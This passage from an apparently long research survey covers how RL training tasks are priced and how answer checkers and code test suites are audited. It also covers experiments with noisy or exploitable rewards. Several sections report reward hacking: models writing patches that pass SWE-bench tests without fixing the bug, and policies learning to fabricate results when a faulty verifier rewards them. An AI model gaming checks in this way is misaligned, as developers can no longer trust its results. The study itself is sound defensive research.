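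At the quoted prices, 103,000 tasks would cost between $21 million and $206 million, at least 50 times the estimate for DeepMath. But the two products are different. A mathematics problem needs no simulated software, and one founder described such problems as easy to create. Another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. Buyers at the quoted prices are paying for tasks that can't be collected from existing sources and for graders that a model can't trick. One founder said such graders take many rounds of testing.

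The largest figure in circulation comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. The report does not establish that Anthropic spent the money, and suppliers looking for investors have an incentive to repeat the figure. At the usual price per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Even that sum would be small compared with computing costs. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

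Mechanize, a task supplier, makes the most explicit argument for paying more for tasks. Its *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a task uses $2,400 of computation over its lifetime, so a developer who saves a few hundred dollars on a poor task may waste much more in training. The estimate assumes five training runs at $480 each, with 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens per run at $15 per million tokens.

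The reasoning is sound, but the total depends heavily on the assumptions. The rollout length is projected a year ahead. Mechanize takes its group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek used 16 for reinforcement learning on the base model, which would cut the total to $600. A developer running its own model may also pay well under $15 per million tokens. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, which are harder to justify if the total is lower.

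Judging by the interviews, quality control seems to be the hardest of the four kinds of work to buy. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", but managing them and controlling quality is. Others agreed that the main constraint was keeping quality up while producing more tasks. SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem, since its problems, fixes and tests were free but errors remained after two rounds of expert review.

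Training tasks probably cost less per item than benchmark tasks. Mechanize says in an interview that AI companies will pay more per item for tests than for training environments, because training needs far more items and researchers want less noise in their measurements. Three reviewers per task may be practical for a set of 500 tasks but not for one of 100,000.

### When models overtake the experts

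When MATH appeared, the best language models scored under 7%. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of its problems to several university students, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right. The researchers estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% if existing trends continued. Four years later, He and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 93.2% on the 500-problem version. The comparison with the medallist is rough, because the medallist had only an hour and made only arithmetic slips. But few people could now write a MATH-style problem that challenges a good model.

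In 2021, OpenAI gave the GSM8K writers draft problems from GPT-3, but most found it easier to start from scratch because the drafts often made no sense. Barber and Denain's interviewees worry instead that contractors will rely on models, and one asked how a company can make sure they are "not just using LLMs". If contractors submit a model's answers as their own, the company is paying for something it could have generated itself.

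Reviewing also becomes harder. Buyers want tasks that the policy rarely solves, and several interviewees set the minimum at a success rate of 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the policy never succeeds, the task may be very hard or it may be broken. One founder's solution is to have a second person solve the task without seeing the answer, which works only as long as someone can solve it.

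Using a model to supply the answers, as He and colleagues did, limits how many hard problems the set can include. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 gets a problem right on a share p of independent attempts. The chance that all three solutions are correct is p³, which is 73% at p = 0.9 but only 3% at p = 0.3. The filter therefore removes most of the problems the model usually gets wrong, which are the ones needed to train a stronger policy. Three matching answers can also all be wrong, and the process would not detect this where the source has no answer.

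OpenAI has responded by paying for more expert work in its own testing. It recommends tasks that specialists write privately, such as those in GDPval, a benchmark on which trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. It calls this approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". Human grading is feasible for occasional tests but not for training.

Zeng and colleagues reuse existing expertise. Many of their environments come from programming contests, where the original task was to write a program. They have the policy work out the program's output by hand, while the environment runs a known solution to get the correct answer. The contest's author and whoever wrote the solution have already done their work, so the environment can run the solution on new inputs, including ones too long for any person to work through.

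## Audits of answer checkers and test suites

Even when the stored answer is correct, the verifier must recognise it in whatever form the policy writes it. One grading error can change the update for a whole group of responses, so a verifier's value depends on how often it errs, whether it accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones, and whether its errors are scattered or fall on the same problems.

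### How a checker compares 1/2 with 0.5

Suppose the answer key lists 0.5 and a rollout ends with 1/2 in a box. A rule-based checker, which uses hand-written rules and no language model, checks the rollout's answer against the key in three steps.

1. Extraction: the program finds the last box in the rollout and keeps its contents. Models usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, so the contents are `\frac{1}{2}`.
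2. Normalization: the program removes differences that don't affect the meaning, such as spaces and dollar signs, and may rewrite `\frac{1}{2}` as 1/2.
3. Equivalence testing: the program compares "1/2" with "0.5". The strings differ, so a checker that only compares strings rejects the answer. A better one works out both as numbers, finds 0.5 each time and accepts. For answers with variables, such as (x+1)² and x²+2x+1, it can use algebra software to confirm that the difference simplifies to zero.

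Each step in checking an answer can go wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite Lambert and colleagues' finding that the answer-extraction method alone can change MATH scores by up to 10 points.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests how checkers compare answers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as turning a fraction into a decimal or adding a full stop. Every rewrite is therefore correct, so any rejection is a false negative and nobody has to judge the answers. The table shows the results for four checkers.

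| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Accepted, without invented answers | Largest cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from *DeepSeekMath* | 95.2% | 87.8% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Cascade of string, number and algebra tests | 87.3% | 88.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 84.1% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 57.5% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

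The last two rows are the same software library with different settings, and they disagree on 49.9% of the rewrites. A paper that says it used Math-Verify without giving the settings therefore omits important information. Most of the failures have little to do with mathematics. For example, a checker may accept an expression but reject it with a full stop at the end, which a programmer can easily fix. Failure to match fractions with decimals, such as 1/2 with 0.5, is a smaller problem. The string normalizer rejected 25.4% of rewrites between the two forms, and Math-Verify in its plain setting rejected 19.1%.

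Models don't write all these variants equally often, so these figures don't estimate how many correct answers a training run loses. Xin also invented 2,000 of the answers to cover rare forms such as sets and intervals, and the third column leaves those out. The four scores don't cover exactly the same rewrites, because Xin excluded from each checker's score the forms it is not claimed to handle.

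The cascade also produced false positives that a designer could easily overlook. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, which is sensible for rounded decimals but lets 10,001 pass when the answer is 10,000. It accepted every whole-number answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more, and none when the correct value was smaller. AIME answers are unaffected because they don't exceed 999, but many counting problems have larger answers.

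### Answers that models actually wrote

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three common checkers on real model output. The study used GPT-4o to judge whether 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematics training sets matched the reference answers. Two people checked 1,000 GPT-4o verdicts, including some on science questions, and agreed closely with them.

The study measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. On answers from the strongest model in the study, all three checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics. Their average recall was 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93, so they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. The checker with the lowest average recall mostly compares strings. On the hardest of the four sets, recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.88.

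In one rejected answer, the model gave an angle as 45° and the key had π/4. Another was a count of the points where the diagonals of a polygon cross. The key had C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four corners out of n, and the model wrote the same quantity as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

Recall was much worse on general science questions, at 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58, which means the three checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of the correct answers. Science allows more ways to write an answer. In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the experts who marked chemistry answers counted "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same, but a rule-based checker can do that only if someone has listed the names. This is a serious obstacle to extending RLVR beyond mathematics with the existing rules, even where good answer keys are available.

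Both audits tested Math-Verify. It accepted about 93% of the correct answers in Huang and colleagues' mathematics sample but only 54% to 80% of Xin's rewrites. This gap suggests that the rewrites contain far more awkward forms than models normally produce.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a larger audit, found an apparently much higher error rate. The team had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. Two language models then reviewed 226,000 boxed answers that a widely used checker had rejected, and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. The team checked 200 of those 87,000 by hand and found that the language models had misjudged one.

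The 38% in *TinyV* is the share of rejected responses that were correct, although the abstract describes it as a share of all model-generated responses. The model wrote about a million responses. If nearly all the responses the checker accepted were correct, it wrongly rejected roughly 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, or 10%. The true figure is somewhat higher if many responses had no boxed answer. This estimate is in line with the 7% to 14% that Huang and colleagues reported, so the two audits agree more closely than their headline numbers do.

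In Xu and colleagues' sample, correct answers were most often marked wrong because the key or the response contained ordinary language. The next most common causes were formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. The rate of these errors was above 50% for one source of problems, a collection of Chinese school mathematics.

These errors also cluster. If the key gives C_n^4 and the checker cannot parse it as a formula, it will probably reject every rollout that writes the formula out, so a group of eight correct answers would be scored as eight failures. Gupta and Joshi cite another study by Xin, which found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors within a group of eight rollouts, where 0 means no tendency to err together and 1 means the errors always coincide. Some of that correlation may only reflect the difficulty of the shared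 problem. Even so, groups with a single false negative, where the other correct answer can still produce the update, are probably less typical than they seem.

### Test suites for short programs

The best-known audit for code concerns HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) enlarged its test suites about 80-fold, from an average of 9.6 tests per problem to 764. Their method, EvalPlus, prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution to generate difficult inputs. A program then makes many small changes to those inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. Running the reference solution on each input gives the expected output.

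The team reran 26 models and compared their pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. The largest drop for any model was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on k. The drops changed the ranking, and two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the new ones.

One incorrect program that passed the original tests was supposed to return the elements common to two lists, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, a Python structure that does not keep its elements in order. The numbers happened to come out sorted with the original test inputs, but not when both lists were 6, 8, 1.

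Adding tests does not remove every error, and it can create new ones. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhang examined programs for MBPP, another set of short Python problems, that had passed the original tests but failed an extended suite. Only about half were wrong. Problem descriptions are often vague about unusual inputs, as Liu and colleagues also found, and a test for such an input may enforce one reading when another is just as reasonable.

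### When the reference itself is wrong

EvalPlus treats the reference solution's output as correct, but Liu and colleagues found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions. Gupta and Joshi put the share with errors at 11%, or about 18 of the 164 problems.

When the reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects correct answers and accepts any that repeat the mistake. Comparing answers with the reference more accurately doesn't fix these errors. Huang and colleagues' precision figure doesn't account for them, because GPT-4o checked whether an answer matched the reference, not whether the reference was right.

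For mathematics, Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that about 20% of the reference labels in PRM800K are wrong, a figure it takes from *DeepSeekMath*. Those labels mark single steps rather than final answers, so the figure is weak evidence about the accuracy of answer keys. It does suggest that paid workers may not mark reasoning reliably.

There is little better evidence on answer keys. The 1.7% disagreement in GSM8K comes from easy problems that the team had already cleaned once. Gupta and Joshi also cite an experiment in which Zhu and Kang collected answers that a checker had marked wrong, intending to use them as false labels. Of these, 16.4% were actually correct and had been rejected because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. Like the figure from *TinyV*, this is a share of the rejected answers, and it doesn't separate faulty keys from faulty comparisons.

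### Software tasks: tests that are too strict and too lenient

SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 software tasks, has errors of both kinds. OpenAI's 2026 review covered 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that requires details of the original fix. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests check behavior that the description does not specify. One such task came from a code change that fixed three separate bugs, and its tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

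The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of failure. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole set is faulty. The rate among the other 362 tasks is unknown. Overly strict tests also favour a model that has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted.

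OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of coding tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers found 249. Most of the faults could make a correct solution fail, but the engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks was tests that covered too little.

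Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked whether the tests in SWE-bench Verified accept patches, or code changes, that don't fix the reported problem. Rajan asked a language model to write such patches for 49 sampled tasks and then ran them. The first version of the audit counted 14 tasks where a patch passed, or 28.5%, and Gupta and Joshi's survey cites that figure. Rajan has since corrected it to 11 tasks, or 22.4%, because on the other three the only patches that passed were in effect the developers' own fix.

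The corrected figure is still uncertain because the 49 tasks come from only two of the 12 projects in the set, and a patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix may be a legitimate alternative. Counting only differences on inputs that the problem report describes lowers the rate to 8.2%. However, a stronger model got such patches past the tests on 57.8% of the same tasks, or 21.8% by the stricter count. Both models had seen part of the developers' fix, which a policy in training would not see. Without it, the stronger model's rate was 32.0%.

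These rates measure how many tasks have a gap in their tests, not how often an ordinary attempt passes because of one. To estimate the latter, Rajan examined 873 patches that the developers of an open coding model had kept as training data because they passed the tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on an input described in the problem report. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering, and a language model that reviewed them judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. Other reviews put the rate between 6.4% and 10.5%. The rate was 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third. No person labelled these cases, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a few in every hundred patches that pass the tests are wrong. The comparable figure for the mathematics checkers was at most about one in a hundred.

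Repairing the tests is slow. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks. A model still found an incorrect patch that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

### Why the errors lean one way

When a checker compares answers with a key, nearly all its errors are false negatives. It rejects correct answers written in a form it doesn't recognise, and wrong answers seldom happen to match the key. A test suite accepts any program that passes all its tests, including programs with faults the tests don't cover, so the errors of a short suite are mostly false positives.

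The same reasoning explains the exceptions. The cascade tolerates rounding differences, so it accepts some wrong whole numbers. A test that requires the function name from the original fix rejects good solutions that use a different name. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what the checker tests and who built it than on whether it is an answer checker or a test suite.

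Developers tend to test for their own fix, as in SWE-bench, while language models write tests that correct code fails. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, write extra tests to block the bad patches. The developers' correct fix failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. Some of these 65 tests imported code from the wrong place, and others required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Adding such tests without checking them would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

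ChatGPT, a weaker model, helped build the much larger HumanEval test suites without this problem. It supplied only the inputs, and the reference solution supplied the expected outputs, so the tests could not reject the reference. Running each new test on a trusted solution gives the same protection but requires a trusted solution for every task. Newer models probably write better tests than Claude Sonnet 4 did, but this check takes little enough effort to be worth keeping.

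### Fixed outputs and a changing policy

Nearly all these audits count errors in a fixed collection of outputs. But outputs change during training, and error rates seem to change with them. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models. They attribute this to the harder problems that only those models solve, which tend to have more complicated answers.

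Xu and colleagues are a partial exception, since they also measured errors during training. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 hard problems and had language models re-mark the rollouts. On average, about 20% of rollouts were correct answers that the checker had rejected. By the end, 47% of the problems for one model and 51% for the other had at least one such error. The team had picked problems with low measured pass rates, and a checker that rejects correct answers lowers those rates, so the selection probably raised these error rates.

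There is less evidence on false positives. Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits of fixed outputs understate how often a policy finds wrong answers that its verifier accepts, but they know of no direct measurement in training. Rajan's audit partly supports this suspicion, because the rate on the same 49 tasks rose from 22.4% to 57.8% when only the attacking model changed. Unlike those attackers, a policy is not instructed to look for gaps in the verifier, but it makes millions of attempts.

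## Controlled experiments with faulty rewards

Several teams have deliberately added errors to a verifier and measured how much worse the trained model became. Audits count a verifier's errors but don't measure their effect on training. If a policy could learn from a verifier that is wrong a third of the time, much of the expert work on answer keys and tests would be unnecessary.

### How two error rates reduce to one number

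Suppose a verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers (the false-positive rate) and rejects a share b of correct ones (the false-negative rate), and that its errors are otherwise random. A correct rollout then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call this Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

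GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward. If a share p of the rollouts is correct, the mean is a + Jp on average. Subtracting it leaves, on average, J(1 − p) for a correct rollout and −Jp for a wrong one. The constant a cancels because every rollout receives it. With a perfect verifier, the two values would be 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J.

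For example, a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3 give J = 0.6. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the expected mean reward is 0.25. A correct rollout receives 0.7 on average, which is 0.45 above the mean, and a wrong one receives 0.1, which is 0.15 below it. With a perfect verifier, these differences would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the faulty verifier's signal has the right direction and 60% of the strength. Swapping the two error rates raises the average reward for both correct and wrong rollouts but leaves the differences from the mean unchanged.

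However, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which depends on the type of error. For a large group with a quarter of its rollouts correct, the standard deviation is 0.433 in the first case and 0.497 when the two error rates are swapped. The verifier with more false positives therefore gives a signal about 13% weaker, despite having the same J. On problems that the policy solves three-quarters of the time, the verifier with more false negatives gives the weaker signal.

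### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, put J into a mathematical model of how GRPO moves probability between correct and wrong answers. In the model, the policy learns if J is above zero, drifts without improving if J is zero, and gets steadily worse if J is negative. As long as J is positive, errors only slow the learning. At J = 0.5, the policy needs about twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy as it would without errors.

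This result assumes that training has no penalty for moving away from a reference model. With the penalty, the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on J, and longer training does not recover the lost accuracy.

To test the predictions, the team trained a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test suites' verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

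| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes at zero, as predicted. It is less certain whether errors only slow the learning, because the runs with faulty verifiers had not caught up when training stopped after 1,410 steps.

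At J = 0.3, false positives do more harm than false negatives. The standard deviation may explain this, since the policy fails most of the problems. In the long-run formulas that Rad and colleagues derive, however, false negatives do more harm. The remaining error eventually shrinks like 1/t², where t is training time, if the verifier has no false negatives, but only like 1/t if it has some. The two results are compatible because the long-run formulas describe a policy that already solves nearly everything. False positives are probably the more harmful error mainly on hard problems.

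By this measure, the audited checkers are good enough, provided their errors are random. The mathematics checkers have a J of roughly 0.85 to 0.9, and even the checkers that rejected about half of correct science answers have a J well above zero.

### Flipped marks in mathematics and code

The most quoted evidence that training can tolerate faulty rewards comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the marks of every rollout for a random 40% of the questions, which gives J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Its score on MATH-500, the 500-problem version of MATH, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct marks. When they reversed the marks for half of the questions, which makes J zero, the training failed.

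A second experiment in the same study makes this result look less impressive. The team replaced the verifier with a reward for using common reasoning phrases, without checking any answers. The score peaked at 70.21% before it declined. Most of the rise from 5% therefore required no information about which answers were right, and training with a verifier whose rewards were reversed on 40% of questions scored less than two points higher than training with the phrase reward.

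Tolerance for faulty rewards also depends on the model. When Lv and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with rewards reversed on 30% of questions, its MATH-500 score fell to zero. J was still positive, at 0.4, so the theory predicts that the model should have learned, though slowly. They attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning.

The distribution of errors within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, using the share of tests passed as the reward. Accurate marks gave a final score of 89.0%. When they reversed the marks of whole groups 20% of the time, the score stayed within one point of that, although the confidence interval allows for a loss of nearly three points. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

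They then compared patterns of error at a fixed rate of 10%. The best score was 90.0% with accurate marks, 89.1% when they reversed the marks for whole groups, and 86.4% when they reversed the marks for individual rollouts. The order was the same for GLM4 9B, a model from another developer. Some of these figures come from only one or two runs, but a plausible reason for the difference is that when all eight rollouts in a group fail, reversing every mark still leaves the update at zero, while reversing one mark creates a single false positive.

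Lv and colleagues had argued the opposite, that flipping the rewards of individual rollouts adds hardly any noise. They used PPO, which does not compare rollouts within a group, so each view could be right for its own algorithm.

Random errors can also greatly reduce accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending mostly on the model. That study used a fixed training length and a penalty for drift, conditions under which lost accuracy does not return. It also left out the usual limit on the size of each update, and restoring the limit recovered about six points in a short test.

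### Wrong answer keys

In most of these experiments, the verifier's errors vary at random each time it grades a problem. A wrong answer key instead repeats the same error. It rejects every correct answer, so J for that problem is at most zero.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the model's own wrong answers as some or all of the answer keys. The drop in average score across five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with all keys wrong. On MATH-500, training entirely on wrong keys lowered the score by 9.0 points and did no better than rewarding the model for any boxed answer.

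The model earned on average 149% more reward from the wrong answer keys than from correct ones, because the wrong keys matched mistakes it already tended to make. Training made it more confident in those mistakes. When given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

Earlier work had found much smaller losses from wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang attribute the difference to the earlier data, in which some of the supposedly wrong keys were actually correct. They removed such keys from their own data. They also tried five modified training algorithms with half of the keys wrong, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys. One of the five was designed to correct for noise, and they had given it the true error rate.

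The same study contains the most direct test of how much expert checking helps. The team took 600 training questions from BIRD, a dataset that asks models to turn English questions into database queries. People had written the reference queries, but when one researcher corrected each item and a second verified the correction, they found that 372 of the 600 (62%) were wrong. The team then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions separately. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected version. Few training sets are likely to have this many errors, so checking an ordinary mathematics set would produce a smaller gain.

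### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Some false positives depend on a feature of the answer that the policy controls. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied these with sums of three to six decimal numbers. They trained the policy with a deliberately faulty verifier and used a program that computes the exact answers to track its true accuracy throughout training. The table shows the share of problems solved on a single attempt after training.

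| Fault added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a feature common in sound working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
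| Accepts any answer with a feature common in poor working | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random faults lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points, even at a rate of 50%. Both models solved roughly one problem in five before training, and fewer after training with the last fault. Yet the theory for random errors rules out such a collapse, because a verifier with this fault never rejects a correct answer and its J therefore cannot fall below zero.

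The theory goes wrong because it treats all wrong answers alike. Early in training, an honest attempt passed about one time in five, while an attempt with the rewarded feature always passed. GRPO therefore reinforced the feature and whatever usually accompanied it. In the last row, the feature tended to appear when the model made up a result without doing the arithmetic, so the policy learned to make up results. In the row above, the feature usually appeared alongside proper working, so the policy kept its ability but stopped improving once nearly every rollout passed.

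To check this explanation, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 more models, each rewarded for using a different short phrase. Phrases that were initially common and appeared in worse-than-average answers led to collapse. Phrases from better-than-average answers led to a plateau. Rarer phrases from poor answers mostly died out and did no harm.

The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. When the team halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value, the initial false-positive rate fell but the trained models were worse. The outcome also depended on the policy. A model that had already learned to follow instructions never produced the feature from the last row, so the fault that ruined the other two models did not harm it. A team therefore can't certify a verifier once and assume it is safe for every policy.

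A loophole is more dangerous when it works reliably. The collapse occurred when the feature earned the reward every time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the policy did not use it. This is a problem for test suites because an incorrect program that passes a fixed set of tests usually passes them every time.

False negatives were much less harmful than false positives. Even when a verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first was nearly all of them, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic as usual. But if a verifier rejects every answer on some topic, the policy can't avoid rejection by changing how it answers, so it learns nothing on that topic.

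These faults are artificial, and real ones may be harder for a policy to find. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang with the real gaps in MBPP's tests. The gaps raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20, and the policy did not exploit them more as training went on. Other policies have found loopholes on their own, including in language models that served as judges. The arithmetic experiments show that a small loophole can ruin training, but not how often ordinary test suites contain one that a policy will find.

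### When random rewards seem to work

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers. J is zero for such rewards, so the model should have learned nothing, but Gupta and Joshi report that its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

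Researchers have proposed three explanations. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. Random rewards raise some probabilities and lower others, and these changes should cancel out. But clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, so the updates still slightly favour what the model already tends to do. This model's tendencies include reasoning in the style of computer code, which apparently suits MATH problems.

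Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen, Li and colleagues argue instead that the gains depend on the model's strength. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small for a model to learn anything from it, and found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

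Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the three studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Memorisation seems the best explanation for the failure on AIME 2025, but it doesn't easily explain the gains in other model families, and there may be more than one cause.

Whichever of the three explanations is right, if random rewards can add 21 points, then a new environment or verifier that adds 20 points to the same model on the same test has not been shown to teach anything. A convincing study needs a comparison run with random rewards, a second model family, and a test newer than the model. Without these checks, gains on Qwen models alone are weak evidence that the rewards were good.

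This affects much of the field, since 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. Many of those studies also use other models, but few trained anything above 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The 72% result of Lv and colleagues is especially open to doubt because it combines a Qwen model with MATH-500 and did not hold for Llama. The arithmetic experiments are more reliable because they used newly generated problems, and the pattern was the same in both model families and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

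### Where expert effort still matters

The tolerance for random errors reduces the need for expert work less than it seems to. Experts mainly write and correct answer keys and tests, and a mistake in either recurs every time the problem comes up. Plesner and colleagues say that their random flips do not represent such persistent blind spots.

The experiments suggest that perfect keys are unnecessary. If having 10% of keys wrong lowers scores by 1.5 points, then an error rate of 2%, near the disagreement that remained in GSM8K, probably lowers them by less than half a point. Paying a third or fourth person to re-solve every problem in such a set would be hard to justify for training. Correcting the BIRD queries, however, was clearly worthwhile because most of the originals were wrong.

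Experts also don't need to anticipate every way of writing a correct answer. False negatives do lower performance, and Gupta and Joshi report that correcting them raised the average score in Xu and colleagues' *TinyV* experiments from 51.8% to 54.5%. But a small language model made the corrections by re-examining rejected answers, which added 6% to the time per step.

Effort on test suites is better focused on the worst ones than spread evenly. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task to predict which tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives. Someone still has to decide the correct behaviour for those 18 cases. Someone also has to read what the policy is being rewarded for, because a loophole that doesn't show up in the initial error rate can later dominate training.

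An accurate check can help even if it is too slow to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifiers with the exact one. Using the exact verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

Errors may be hardest to avoid in answer keys that language models supply. For example, a mistake that DeepSeek-R1 made consistently could have passed DeepMath's agreement filter. Training would then reward a policy that tends to make the same mistake for repeating it, as in Zhu and Kang's experiments. Such mistakes are most likely on the hardest problems, where few people could correct the key.

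## Transfer experiments: whether skills learned from games and puzzles carry over

A program can check the result of a game, or a completed Sudoku grid, by applying the rules. In tic-tac-toe, it checks eight lines for three in a row. If the program has a bug, fixing it once corrects the check for all future games.

Games can also keep the difficulty suited to the policy throughout training. In self-play, the policy plays against itself, so its opponent improves at the same pace. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way in *SPIRAL*. At three points in training, the policy won between 50.9% and 52.3% of its games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier. When they instead used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as a fixed opponent, the win rate climbed from 0% to 62.5%.

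The result of a game is a noisy measure of how good the player's decisions were. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and a single round of betting, a player who correctly folds the lowest card still loses a chip, so the training update may discourage a good decision. Such errors average out over many games, and playing more games requires only computation.

Training on games and puzzles is useful only if the model learns something beyond them. Yu and colleagues argue that it usually does not, but they did not test this themselves, so the claim depends on other people's experiments.

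### What an early game experiment measured

*True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, in the cooking game Overcooked and the household simulator VirtualHome. The trained policies did well on eight tasks they had not practised. The team also ran standard language benchmarks to check whether the training had damaged the model's other abilities, and found no significant loss. This is some evidence against harm, but the test was not meant to look for gains in mathematics or code.

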